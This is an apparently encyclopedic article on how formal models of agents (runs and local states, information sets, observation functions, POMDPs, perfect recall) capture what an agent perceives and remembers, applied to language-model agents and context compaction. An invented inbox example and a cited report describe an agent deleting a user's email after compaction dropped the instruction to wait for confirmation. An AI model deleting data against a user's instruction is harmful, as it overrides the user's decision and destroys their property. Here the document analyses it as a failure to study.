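# Memory and perception assumptions in formal models of AI agents

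## How formal models describe what an agent knows

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of the situations the agent can be in, the information it has in each, and the actions it can take. Logicians, economists and computer scientists use such models to prove things about agents, such as that a card player cannot know an opponent's hand, or that a program will never take a forbidden step. The agent may be a person, a computer on a network or an AI system.

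Any formal model of what an agent knows makes assumptions about perception (what information reaches the agent from the world) and memory (how much of that information the agent retains). These assumptions are often part of the definitions, where readers can easily miss them, and changing one can reverse a conclusion. For example, many AI agents that run on language models carry out long tasks for a user and regularly drop part of the record of what they have done, so a theorem about an agent that forgets nothing may be false for them.

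The vocabulary comes from epistemic logic and game theory. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, goes back to work by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in 1962, and computer scientists adapted it to networks of machines around 1990. Game theory represents what a player knows with an information set, a concept John von Neumann introduced while studying poker.

### Runs, points and local states

Joseph Halpern's *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* describes the first of these vocabularies, the runs-and-systems model. At every moment, each agent is in a local state, which contains all the information the agent can access. The environment's state contains everything else that is relevant, such as the order of the undealt cards or a message still in transit. A global state is a tuple (ℓₑ, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) made up of the environment's state and the local states of the n agents.

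A run is a function from times 0, 1, 2, … to global states, and it represents one complete possible history of the system. The initial global state of run r is r(0), and the next is r(1). A run r paired with a time m is called a point, written (r, m), and rᵢ(m) is the local state of agent i at that point. A system is a set of runs. In Halpern's illustration, the system for bridge is the set of all possible games of bridge, and each run specifies one deal, one round of bidding and one course of play.

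The framework lets the modeller choose what a local state contains, a choice that Halpern says can be far from trivial. A poker player's local state might include the cards in her hand, the other cards she has seen, the bets so far and whatever she has learned about her opponents' strategies. If she is forgetful, it will omit some of the bets. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* stresses that a local state need not encode the agent's earlier local states. The condition that it does, called perfect recall, is an additional assumption. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) suggests, as a rule of thumb, including the local information that the agent may use when deciding which actions to take. This rule is harder to apply when a system has several stores of data and the part that makes decisions reads only one of them.

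Runs usually come from a protocol, a function from an agent's local states to actions or to probability distributions over actions. The modeller adds a set of initial global states, a protocol for the environment (which covers, for example, the possibility that messages get lost) and a rule for how actions change the global state. The system consists of every run that these can produce. Since a protocol takes only the local state as its input, an agent with the same local state at two points must have the same action, or the same probability distribution over actions, at both.

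### Knowledge as truth at every indistinguishable point

Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if the agent has the same local state at both. In symbols, (r, m) ∼ᵢ (r′, m′) when rᵢ(m) = r′ᵢ(m′). The definition of knowledge builds on this relation. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, write Kᵢφ for "agent i knows φ" and give it this condition:

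> Kᵢφ is true at (r, m) exactly when φ is true at every point (r′, m′) such that (r, m) ∼ᵢ (r′, m′).

A poker player who holds the ace of spades knows that no opponent has it, because she holds it in every deal consistent with her current local state. She does not know whether her opponent has a king, because the opponent has one in some of those deals but not in others. The points being compared may also be at different times, unless the model includes synchrony, the assumption that the agent can always tell what time it is.

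Under this definition, an agent can know only what is true, because each point is indistinguishable from itself. The agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the derivation. The definition therefore covers the information available to an agent, but not the effort of using it. This is a limitation for language models, which can have a sentence in their context and still fail to act on it.

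An outside modeller ascribes this knowledge to the agent. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* describes the framework's purpose this way, and the definition doesn't require the agent to represent φ or be able to report it. The ascribed knowledge also depends on which runs are in the system. Removing runs leaves fewer points at which φ might fail, so the agent "knows" more. If the modeller leaves out a possibility by mistake, the agent in the model therefore "knows" something that the real agent does not. For example, if the modeller forgets that the deck contains kings, the player in the model "knows" that her opponent has none.

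### Game trees and information sets

Game theorists usually start from a tree. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which the game starts at the root, each branch is an action, and each endpoint carries a payoff for every player. Every other node belongs to a player or to chance, which moves with fixed probabilities. The modeller then sorts each player's nodes into information sets. A player who reaches an information set knows that she is at one of its nodes but cannot tell which, so the same actions must be available at all of them. Like a protocol, a strategy is a rule from information to action, and it assigns to each information set either an action or a probability distribution over actions.

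Tewolde and colleagues illustrate information sets with a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right once before the whistle and again just before the kick, and she scores only if the two choices agree and the goalkeeper dives the other way. The goalkeeper's nodes share an information set because he cannot see her choice. The shooter's second decision also has an information set with more than one node, because by then she has forgotten her first choice. An information set shows which nodes a player cannot tell apart, but not whether she never had the information or had it and forgot it.

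Translating between the two vocabularies is mostly straightforward. Halpern shows that the modeller need not draw information sets, because the local states determine them. Points with the same local state form a set. A randomised protocol is essentially what game theorists call a behavioural strategy. One small difference is that in the runs model an agent has an information set at every point, including those where somebody else moves.

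The translation can fail if the modeller draws the information sets without asking what produces them. Halpern's example is a game from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A chance move puts a lone player at node x₁ or x₂, and she can see which. At either node she may choose S or B, and B leads to a second choice between L and R, at x₃ if she came from x₁ and at x₄ if she came from x₂. The tree puts x₃ and x₄ in one information set because by then she has forgotten the chance move. The best plan she can make in advance is S at x₁, B at x₂ and R at the later set. But if she finds herself at x₁, she would do better to switch to a plan with B there and L later. If she switches and remembers her new plan, she can infer from it at the second choice that she came through x₁, so she can distinguish x₃ from x₄ even though the tree puts them in the same information set.

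Halpern resolves the apparent inconsistency by making the modeller decide whether the current plan is part of the local state. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* reaches the same conclusion, and allows modellers to identify information sets with local states only where the sets properly represent the player's knowledge. *From rules to runs* (2015) adds a case that involves no forgetting. A player who knows that her opponent is rational, and knows what he prefers, can sometimes work out which node of an information set she is at, because he would never have moved to the other one. Her knowledge of his preferences has removed some runs from the system.

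### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a function from one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to another, and it keeps nothing between calls. Developers therefore send the full conversation history with each request, which is the default in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness, the program around the model, works in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines instructions, tool descriptions and the user's message into an input, calls the model, runs any tool that the output requests, appends the result to the input and calls the model again, until the output is a message for the user. The input grows with each round and is limited by the context window, the largest input the model can take in one call. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives 1 million tokens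 for Claude Fable 5.2. Near the limit, typically at 90 to 95 percent of it according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the harness performs compaction, which replaces the accumulated context with a shorter selection or summary, and continues from there.

Compaction need not destroy any information. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents often keep the full transcript in storage, and only the amount the model can read in one call is limited. In principle, the harness could write a fresh summary from the full transcript for every query. With a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, the paper calculates that each query would cost $8 to read the history and $5 to write the summary at Claude Fable 5's rates, and that generating the summary would take about 26 minutes. Deployed agents mostly carry the compacted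 context forward instead, so each later compaction starts from the output of the previous one.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the agent's choice of action as a = π(o, m, Q), where o is the current observation, m is whatever the agent has retrieved from memory for this step, and Q is the task. The memory store as a whole is not an input. By the rule of thumb above, the local state when the agent chooses is then o, m and Q, which in practice means the text in the model's context. A transcript on disk belongs to the environment until something loads part of it back into the context.

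### An inbox agent in two runs

In an invented example, an agent helps a user tidy an email inbox. The system has two runs, which differ in what the user asks for. In both, the context window fills up while the agent is reading mail, before it has deleted anything.

| Time | Event | Context in run A | Context in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user writes | "suggest deletions, but do not act until I confirm" | "suggest deletions and carry them out" |
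| 2 | The agent reads the mail | the same message, then a long list of emails | the same message, then the same list |
| 3 | The harness compacts | "task: clean the inbox" | "task: clean the inbox" |

Let the local state be the context, and let φ be the statement "the user wants to confirm before any deletion", which is true throughout run A and false throughout run B. At time 1 the two contexts differ, so the agent knows φ at the point (A, 1). At time 3 the contexts are identical, so the agent cannot distinguish (A, 3) from (B, 3). Since φ is true at (A, 3) and false at (B, 3), the agent knows neither φ nor its negation at either point. The user in run A has not withdrawn the instruction, so the agent stopped knowing φ only because its local state changed.

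Suppose that the protocol, given the context "task: clean the inbox", deletes with probability p and otherwise waits. Then the agent violates the user's instruction in run A with probability p, and fails to do its job in run B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the protocol, and better reasoning by the model cannot change that. Adding a third action, asking the user, can change it, because the agent can ask in both runs, although the question is needless in run B. In the corresponding game tree, the user moves first, and the agent's two nodes at time 3 lie in one information set although its nodes at time 1 did not.

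Small changes to the model alter the verdict:

- Suppose that every user of this product wants to confirm, so that run B can never happen. The agent then knows φ at time 3 even though its context contains no trace of the instruction, and a protocol that always waits will serve it perfectly well.
- Suppose that the summary in run A drops the instruction but keeps a plan which the instruction had shaped, such as "next: show the list to the user". If no such line appears in run B, the contexts differ and the agent can still tell the runs apart, much like the player who remembers her change of plan.
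- Suppose that the modeller counts the stored transcript as part of the local state. On paper the agent now knows φ at time 3. But the model chooses its next action without reading the transcript, so this knowledge has no influence on what happens to the emails.

The third change is the dangerous one, because someone who inspects the system and finds a complete log on disk could easily mistake it for memory. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this example with a working agent, after reports of an agent that had deleted a user's email.

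Suppose somebody claims to have proved the inbox agent safe, in that it never deletes without confirmation once the user has told it to wait. The proof would probably have three steps: the agent knows φ when the message arrives, it goes on knowing φ for as long as φ is true, and its protocol makes it wait whenever it knows φ. The first and last steps may be sound, but the second is an assumption about memory, and compaction breaks it. A modeller therefore has to ask which assumptions any such conclusion rests on and whether the system meets them. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi work with four optional assumptions, including perfect recall and synchrony, which give 16 kinds of system, and they warn that the properties of knowledge depend on the choice "in subtle ways". The assumption a proof needs can also be much weaker than the one its author wrote down. For example, the second step would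 hold if a harness copied the user's instructions word for word into every compacted context, even if the agent forgot every email it had read.

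## Specifying what the agent observes

The inbox agent lost an instruction it had once received. It never observes other facts, such as whether the user keeps a backup of the mail. A modeller therefore has to decide what an agent can observe before asking what it remembers. Consider a single moment, so that memory plays no role. Let S be the set of possible states of the world, and write s ∼ t if the agent cannot tell state s from state t by what it observes now.

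### Full observation and observation functions

The simplest assumption is full observation, under which s ∼ t only if s and t are the same state. The agent then knows every true statement about the present state of the world. This suits a chess program, which reads the whole board. It is also useful as a limiting case, because if an agent cannot do a task even with full observation, better sensors will not help. The assumption is too strong for most agents, since an email agent modelled this way would know that a backup existed even if nobody had mentioned it.

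The usual alternative is an observation function f, which assigns to each state what the agent sees there. Two states s and t are indistinguishable exactly when f(s) = f(t). The function partitions the set of states S into cells, with each state in exactly one cell. The agent knows which cell it is in, but not which state.

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring systems while they run, defines such a function by listing the propositions each agent can see. A set σ contains the atomic propositions that are true at a given step, and agent a sees only those in its own list APₐ, so obsₐ(σ) = σ ∩ APₐ. Suppose the propositions are p, r and e, where e means that an error has occurred, and the agent sees only p and r. It then observes the sequence {p}{p, e}{r} as {p}{p}{r}, with no trace of the error. It observes {p}{e}{r} as {p}∅{r}, and the empty step may reveal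 the error. In *A Logic of Revelation and Concealment*, van der Hoek, Iliev and Wooldridge likewise let each agent perceive a subset of the Boolean variables.

An agent can sometimes know a fact that it cannot see. Bollig compares systems that normally produce p for ever and in which the agent never sees e directly:

- If every error leads, after one more p, to r for ever, the agent learns of the error as soon as it sees r.
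- If the system goes on producing p after an error, the agent never learns of it.
- If r always follows an error but may take any number of steps to appear, the agent always finds out in the end, but nobody can promise by when.

All three systems have the same observation function and differ only in their sets of possible runs, so describing the sensors alone does not fully specify the model.

The runs model of the previous section uses local states, while Bollig uses observation functions. In *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2018), Barrière, Maubert and colleagues regard both, and relations such as ∼, as essentially equivalent, so a modeller can pick whichever is easiest to write down.

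### How a partition produces the S5 principles

Because s ∼ t means f(s) = f(t), ∼ is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive (s ∼ s), symmetric (if s ∼ t then t ∼ s) and transitive (if s ∼ t and t ∼ u then s ∼ u). Logicians call the resulting laws of knowledge S5. Three of the axioms that Halpern and colleagues list depend on these properties, and each has a short proof.

If the agent knows φ, then φ is true (Kφ ⇒ φ). As shown in the previous section, this follows because every point is indistinguishable from itself (reflexivity).

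If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it (Kφ ⇒ KKφ), a principle called positive introspection. Suppose the agent knows φ at s. Take any t with s ∼ t and any u with t ∼ u. Because ∼ is transitive, s ∼ u, so φ holds at u. Since φ holds at every such u, the agent knows φ at t. This is true for every t with s ∼ t, so at s the agent knows that it knows φ.

Negative introspection holds, meaning that if the agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not (¬Kφ ⇒ K¬Kφ). Suppose the agent does not know φ at state s. Then φ is false at some state v that the agent cannot tell from s (s ∼ v). For any t with s ∼ t, symmetry and transitivity give t ∼ v, so the agent does not know φ at t either. Since this is true of every such t, the agent knows at s that it does not know φ.

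Suppose an agent's tool reports only whether a mail folder is empty. If the folder holds one message, the agent knows that the folder is not empty, and knows that it knows this. It does not know that there is exactly one message, and it knows that it does not know this.

*Knowing the Model* (2016) reasons in the other direction, from an agent's knowledge to the partition. It counts t as possible at s if everything the agent knows at s is true at t, and proves that this relation must be an equivalence relation if the agent's knowledge obeys the S5 laws. Those laws require an agent to always know the limits of its own knowledge, so anyone who doubts that real agents do has a reason to doubt the partition.

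### Noisy observation

An observation function gives one fixed result for each state. Real sensors and software tools make mistakes, and control theorists model these with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the version that Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025), in *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces*, use, a POMDP consists of:

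- sets of states x, actions u and observations y;
- a probability distribution over the initial state;
- a transition kernel T(x′ | x, u), the probability that action u in state x leads to state x′;
- an observation channel O(y | x), the probability of observing y in state x;
- a cost c(x, u) for each step, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that gives later costs less weight.

The agent never sees x. It chooses each action from the history of its observations and earlier actions, hₜ = (y₀, …, yₜ, u₀, …, uₜ₋₁), and tries to minimise the expected value of the sum of βᵗc(xₜ, uₜ). From the history it can compute a belief b, which is a probability for each state and also serves as a summary of the history. With finitely many states, Bayes' rule updates the belief after action u and observation y:

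> b′(x′) is proportional to O(y | x′) · Σₓ T(x′ | x, u) b(x).

Suppose an agent checks whether a backup exists before it deletes any mail. It starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to there being a backup. Its search tool returns "found" with probability 0.9 if there is a backup and 0.2 if there is none. After one "found", the probability of a backup is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. The agent then waits an hour, during which a clean-up job deletes any existing backup with probability 0.1. That lowers the probability of a backup to about 0.74. A second "found" raises it to (0.74 × 0.9) / (0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.2), or about 0.93.

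The second update is correct only if the tool's errors are independent given the state. If the tool uses an out-of-date index, it will probably repeat the same mistake, so the second answer adds very little information. Including the condition of the index in the state fixes this.

Full observation is the special case in which the channel always returns the state itself, and an observation function is the case in which O(f(x) | x) = 1. Whether to allow noise depends on what the modeller wants to conclude. Under the definition of knowledge, after two answers, or even a hundred, the agent does not know that a backup exists, because a run without a backup could produce the same answers. This strict definition suits a proof that something will never happen. A decision that weighs losing a mailbox against asking a needless question requires probabilities, so somebody has to estimate the 0.9 and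 the 0.2. Kara and colleagues also study agents that round fine-grained measurements into a finite number of bins. Rounding discards information, and they bound the resulting loss under certain regularity conditions.

Noise alone does not violate the S5 principles. The modeller can put the tool's errors in the environment's state and the tool's answers in the agent's local state. Two points are then indistinguishable to the agent when the tool's answers match, so indistinguishability is still an equivalence relation.

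### Indistinguishability that is not transitive

In some cases, ∼ appears not to be an equivalence relation. If it means "tastes the same as", for example, it is not transitive, because a taster cannot tell a cup of coffee with n grains of sugar from one with n + 1, for any n, but can easily tell a cup with none from a cup with 1,000.

A model with three cups is enough to show how introspection fails. Let the cups contain 0, 1 and 2 grains, let the taster confuse cups that differ by at most one grain, and let φ be "there is at most one grain". At 0 she considers 0 and 1 possible, so she knows φ. At 1 she considers 0, 1 and 2 possible, so she does not. Positive introspection fails at 0 because she knows φ there but considers 1 possible, where she would not know it. Negative introspection fails at 1 because she does not know φ there but considers 0 possible, where she would know it. Only the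 truth principle still holds. The two failures are connected. Negative introspection corresponds to the relation being Euclidean (if s ∼ t and s ∼ u then t ∼ u), and *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* cites the standard result that a reflexive Euclidean relation is transitive, so a reflexive relation that is not transitive, like this one, cannot be Euclidean.

Philosophers have taken such cases seriously as models of perception. In an example from Timothy Williamson, someone looks at a clock and can tell only roughly where the minute hand points. *Uncertainty About Evidence* (2019) gives models of this case that obey a margin-of-error principle. Under this principle, the range of positions the evidence leaves open always extends past the true position on both sides. Unless the evidence rules out nothing, some of these ranges partly overlap, so they do not form a partition. In one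 version, the width of the margin can vary somewhat independently of the hand's position.

Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, argues that the partition can be kept. He imagines a robot whose sweetness sensor divides the number of grains by ten and rounds down, with an error of up to four grains before rounding. A reading of 0 can then come from any cup with 0 to 13 grains, and a reading of 1 from any cup with 6 to 23. Since two identical cups can give readings one apart, the robot reports two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most one. Its reports are not transitive, because readings of 0 and 1 count as equal, and so do 1 and 2, but 0 and 2 do not. But the robot perceives a reading. If a state includes the reading as well as the number of grains, "has the same reading as" is an equivalence relation and both introspection principles hold again.

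The two treatments differ on whether an agent has exact access to its own perception. A person judging sweetness may not have it, but a program that stores its reading as a number does. So, in the relevant sense, does a language model, because its input is a definite string of tokens. Halpern's treatment is therefore the better default for software. A modeller who uses it should not infer the agent's indistinguishability relation from its reports, because a language model might call each of a series of lightly edited documents "the same" as the one before and still notice that the last differs from the first.

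### Observation power that changes during a run

So far the agent's way of observing has stayed fixed, but in practice it can change during a task. A user may give the agent access to a calendar, or a connection to a mail server may fail. Barrière and colleagues model such changes by adding an operator Δᵒ to a logic of knowledge and time. Their model has one indistinguishability relation for each observation power o, and Δᵒφ means that φ is true once the agent switches to o. They assume that the agent remembers all its observations and can count steps. Two histories are then indistinguishable if they have the same length and, at every step, look the same under every observation power the agent used at that step.

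Their security example shows why the operator is needed. A system has two clearance levels and a secret p, which is true only in state s₅. When the system reaches s₅, a user at level 1 has narrowed the possibilities to s₄ and s₅, while a user at level 2 can tell s₅ from s₄ but not from s₆. A user who stays at either level never learns p. But a user who starts at level 1 and switches to level 2 at this moment can combine the two views and learn p, because {s₄, s₅} ∩ {s₅, s₆} = {s₅}. An auditor who checked each level separately would miss this leak. The same risk applies to an AI agent whose permissions change during a task, if it retains what it learned under the old ones.

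Barrière and colleagues define a fault-tolerant form of diagnosis, in which a monitor must still be able to tell two conditions apart after a sensor fails. A system can pass this test even if it would have failed with the sensor missing from the start, because the sensor may have supplied the information the monitor needed before it broke.

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a finite model satisfies a formula. For a single agent, Barrière and colleagues' algorithm tracks the set I of states the agent considers possible. When the system moves to a new state, the algorithm replaces I with those successors of I's members that look like the new state under the current observation power. When the observation power changes, it removes from I the states that the new power can rule out. The running time is exponential in the size of the model and the formula, but only linear in the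 number of observation powers. With several agents, it is a tower of k exponentials, where k is the depth of nested knowledge ("a knows that b knows p" has depth 2). These bounds match the upper bounds already known for agents with fixed observation and perfect recall, so letting observation change does not raise the complexity class. A more obvious method, which copies the model for every observation power and then uses existing algorithms, takes time exponential in the number of powers.

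If there are several agents, they must all notice every change. If agent a gained access to a folder without b noticing, b could form a false belief about what a knows, which contradicts the truth principle of S5. Teams of AI agents will often break this condition because one agent may get a new tool while the others keep working.

### What a language-model agent observes

In a language-model agent, the POMDP observations y are the user messages, tool results and documents that the harness loads, and the actions u are the model's replies and tool calls. As long as nothing has been removed, the context contains the full history hₜ, along with fixed instructions.

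These observations provide different kinds of evidence. In *Perception and Change in Update Logic*, van Eijck distinguishes perceiving that something is the case from receiving a message that it is, and notes that standard update logics treat the two alike. If a user writes "I have backed up the folder", the agent observes only that the user wrote this. A model that includes the backup itself in the agent's observation assumes that users are never wrong. A directory listing is closer to perception, but it is also text from a program that can fail.

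The harness may also shorten a result before the model sees it. Suppose a tool reads a log of 5,000 lines and returns the first 100 and the last 100. The observation function should then describe those 200 lines, and all logs that differ only in the middle fall into one cell. If the harness adds a note such as "4,800 lines omitted", the agent can tell that it has missed something. Without the note, the shortened log looks like a complete log of 200 lines. The model's whole input can be shortened in the same way. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of up to 1 million tokens and cut the middle out of any input too long for a model's context window.

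Agents can also observe by searching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement (September 2026) describes a coding agent feature that keeps earlier context windows searchable, so the model can look up a requirement it did not write in its notes. In a formal model, the search is an action and its result is an observation. An agent with no hint that the requirement exists may never search for it.

### Text in the context that the model does not use

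Even a sentence that reaches the context intact may have no effect on what the agent does. A language model computes its output from the whole input, but it can give the same output for two inputs that differ in one important sentence. When the model produces a token, its attention mechanism assigns weights to the earlier tokens. Each set of weights adds up to one, so more weight on other text leaves less for the relevant text. Evidence that irrelevant text interferes more when it looks like the relevant text is limited. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared distracting text in the same format as the relevant text with unrelated filler. The distracting text clearly lowered accuracy in only one of three models, by 11.1 percentage points.

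A modeller can treat this failure in two ways. One is to keep the whole context as the local state and attribute the failure to the protocol, so that the agent has the information but acts badly on it. This is the right choice for proving what an agent could do with its information, and it preserves the S5 principles. The other is to treat reading as a noisy channel from the context to whatever influences the output, with an error rate that depends on the length of the context and the position of the text. This is better for predicting behaviour, but the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that overlooks an instruction once may overlook it again on the same input.

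Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show how large those error rates can be. Huang and colleagues averaged each model's scores over inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and again over inputs of up to 1 million. The overall score was 24.3% lower on average over the wider range, with losses from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7. Scores fell most on retrieval and question answering. Some of the loss must come from truncating inputs for models with shorter windows, so the figures don't separate the effect of text a model never received from that of text it failed to use. *General Decision Models* (2026) finds declines at much shorter lengths, and all three models it tested made least use of evidence near the middle of the context. OpenAI reports results on a test that hides eight related items in a long text, and Huang and colleagues use a version of the same test to measure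 retrieval.

| Model and task | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, mixed long-text tasks (*General Decision Models*) | 93.5% at 4,000–8,000 tokens | 74.5% at about 20,000 |
| GPT-5.2, retrieval (Huang and colleagues) | 88.2 averaged up to 128,000 | 47.3 averaged up to 1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, eight hidden items (OpenAI) | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000 | 73.8% at 512,000–1 million |
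| GPT-6 Astra, eight hidden items (OpenAI) | 100.0% at 256,000–512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000–1 million |

The last row shows that finding planted items, which was hard for earlier models, is close to solved. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that need a single piece of evidence. One Gemini 3 model kept 100% accuracy on these at every length up to 1 million characters. Questions that require combining several pieces were harder.

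Even models that retrieve facts well have difficulty combining them. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave eight models descriptions of scientific papers with their reference lists and asked whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. When the chain ran through 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing and mostly answered "no". Every fact they needed was in the context, but they seem to have stopped searching too early. More reasoning effort did not reliably help. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra.

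*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. It dropped similarly when that information was placed directly before the question. The paper proposes having the model recite the relevant evidence before it attempts the problem, which turns a long-context task into a short-context one.

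In the formal model, an agent that lacks a fact knows that it lacks it (negative introspection) and can choose to ask. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on a related ability. Between context lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points, though one model showed no decline. Much of the decline came from invented answers about things that the documents never mentioned. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate of such answers rose from 41.7% to 53.9%. A designer who relies on an agent to ask when it lacks a fact, such as an inbox agent whose context contains no confirmation, should measure how often it does so at the context lengths it will work with.

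## Specifying what the agent remembers

An observation function describes what information an agent receives at each moment. A model needs a separate assumption about how much of it the agent remembers. An information set combines the two. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, argue for separating the flow of information that a game's rules give a player from the stock that the player retains.

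In Battigalli and Generoso's chess example, two amateurs who don't write down their moves see each move as it happens, but nothing reminds them of the earlier ones. On an online platform, the complete list of moves stays on the screen. Battigalli and Generoso call this feedback cumulative, because each new message also contains the earlier information. With cumulative feedback, even a player with no memory can act as if she remembered the whole game. A language model is in the same position as long as the harness sends it the full conversation with every call.

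Battigalli and Generoso also show that different combinations of information flow and memory can produce the same information sets. A designer therefore can't tell from the information sets alone whether to change what the agent receives or what it stores.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives a general form for memory updates, Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ). The function U computes the next memory from the current one, the latest input, the agent's action, the feedback from the environment and any reward. U can append, summarise, merge duplicates or delete.

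### Six amounts of memory

In *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden define four standard options by what goes into the local state: the current observation, the current observation plus a clock, and two forms of perfect recall. The table adds two more that are common in practice, a fixed window and finite-state memory. The last column shows the local state of an agent that has observed x, x, y, y, x, x, x at times 0 to 6.

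| Memory | Local state at time m | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | the observation at time m | x |
| Observation plus clock | m and the observation at time m | (6, x) |
| Fixed window | the last w observations | xxx, for w = 3 |
| Finite-state memory | the current observation and a stored value with finitely many possibilities, updated at each step | (yes, x), if the value records whether y has ever appeared |
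| Asynchronous perfect recall | all observations so far, without consecutive repeats | xyx |
| Synchronous perfect recall | all observations so far | xxyyxxx |

One option keeps at least as much as another if its local state always determines the other's. By this test, the current observation keeps the least and synchronous perfect recall keeps the most, but the options between them cannot all be ranked. For example, the state (6, x) does not show that y ever appeared, and the state xyx does not show the time. If the number of possible observations is finite, a fixed window is a special case of finite-state memory, and often a poor one. A window of 1,000 observations loses a user's instruction after 1,000 more steps, while a single stored bit meaning "wait for confirmation" can be kept indefinitely.

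An agent that remembers more knows at least as many facts about the world, because a finer local state leaves fewer points that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one and at which a fact might be false. This does not hold for facts about the agent's own ignorance, because remembering more can make those facts false.

### Four conditions on a system

The table defines memory by its contents. Theorems usually assume something more abstract, a condition on the whole system of runs. To state these conditions, Halpern and colleagues use an agent's local-state sequence at a point (r, m), which lists the local states the agent has been in during run r up to time m, leaving out consecutive repeats. If the agent has gone through l, l, l′, l, l, the sequence is l, l′, l. Halpern and colleagues then define four conditions:

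- **Perfect recall:** if (r, m) ∼ (r′, m′), the agent has the same local-state sequence at both points.
- **No learning:** if (r, m) ∼ (r′, m′), the agent goes through the same local states from both points onwards, again leaving out consecutive repeats.
- **Synchrony:** if (r, m) ∼ (r′, m′), then m = m′.
- **Unique initial state:** r(0) = r′(0) for all runs r and r′.

Under perfect recall, the agent's present local state determines everything it has experienced. No learning is the corresponding assumption about the future, that if the agent cannot tell two runs apart now, it never will. Most useful agents violate this, because a message that differs between two previously indistinguishable runs lets the agent tell them apart. The assumption holds for a program that reads all its input at the start and then computes deterministically, since each local state determines the next.

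An agent can satisfy synchrony without a literal clock if it keeps a log that gains one entry at every step and is never shortened, because the log's length gives the time. An agent with finitely many local states cannot satisfy synchrony in an endless run, because each moment needs its own local state.

A unique initial state is a condition on global states, so starting the agent with an empty memory is not enough to satisfy it. Even if the inbox agent's context is empty at time 0 in both runs, the condition fails if the user already wants to confirm deletions in run A but not in run B, because the environment's state then differs between the runs. The condition can hold only if the modeller has the user decide later.

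In a synchronous system, a unique initial state and no learning together imply perfect recall, trivially, because the agent can never tell any two runs apart and so has no distinction to forget. Halpern and colleagues state this implication for a single agent without requiring synchrony, but it needs synchrony or a similar condition. A counterexample is a system with just one run, in which the agent's local state alternates forever between a and b. The initial state is unique, and the agent learns nothing, since its future looks the same every time it is in state a. But it does not have perfect recall, because it is in state a at both time 0 and time 2, while its sequence of local states is a at time 0 and a, b, a at time 2.

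Of the six options in the table, only the last guarantees both synchrony and perfect recall. The clock guarantees only synchrony, and asynchronous perfect recall guarantees only recall. The other three guarantee neither, though a particular system may still satisfy the conditions. For example, an agent that keeps only its current observation has perfect recall if that observation is a complete log.

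### Equivalent forms of perfect recall

Halpern and colleagues prove that four statements are equivalent. Form (a) is the definition above, and each of the others begins with two indistinguishable points, (r, m) ∼ (r′, m′):

- **(b)** The two histories up to these points split into the same number of consecutive blocks, and every point in a block is indistinguishable from every point in the corresponding block of the other history.
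- **(c)** If m > 0, then either (r, m − 1) ∼ (r′, m′), or there is an earlier time l < m′ such that (r, m − 1) ∼ (r′, l) and (r, m) ∼ (r′, k) for every k with l < k ≤ m′.
- **(d)** For every k ≤ m there is a k′ ≤ m′ such that (r, k) ∼ (r′, k′).

Histories that split up as in form (b) are called concordant. Van der Meyden's *Properties of Knowledge and Time* gives the example of the sequences aaabbaacc… and abaaaaaaaaaaaaaacc…, which are concordant because both reduce to a, b, a, c and so on. Form (c) involves only one step back, so it can be used to find the step at which recall fails. Form (d) is usually the easiest to check by hand. It means that everything the agent has experienced in one run has a counterpart in the other. In other words, an agent that has ruled out a run never again considers it possible.

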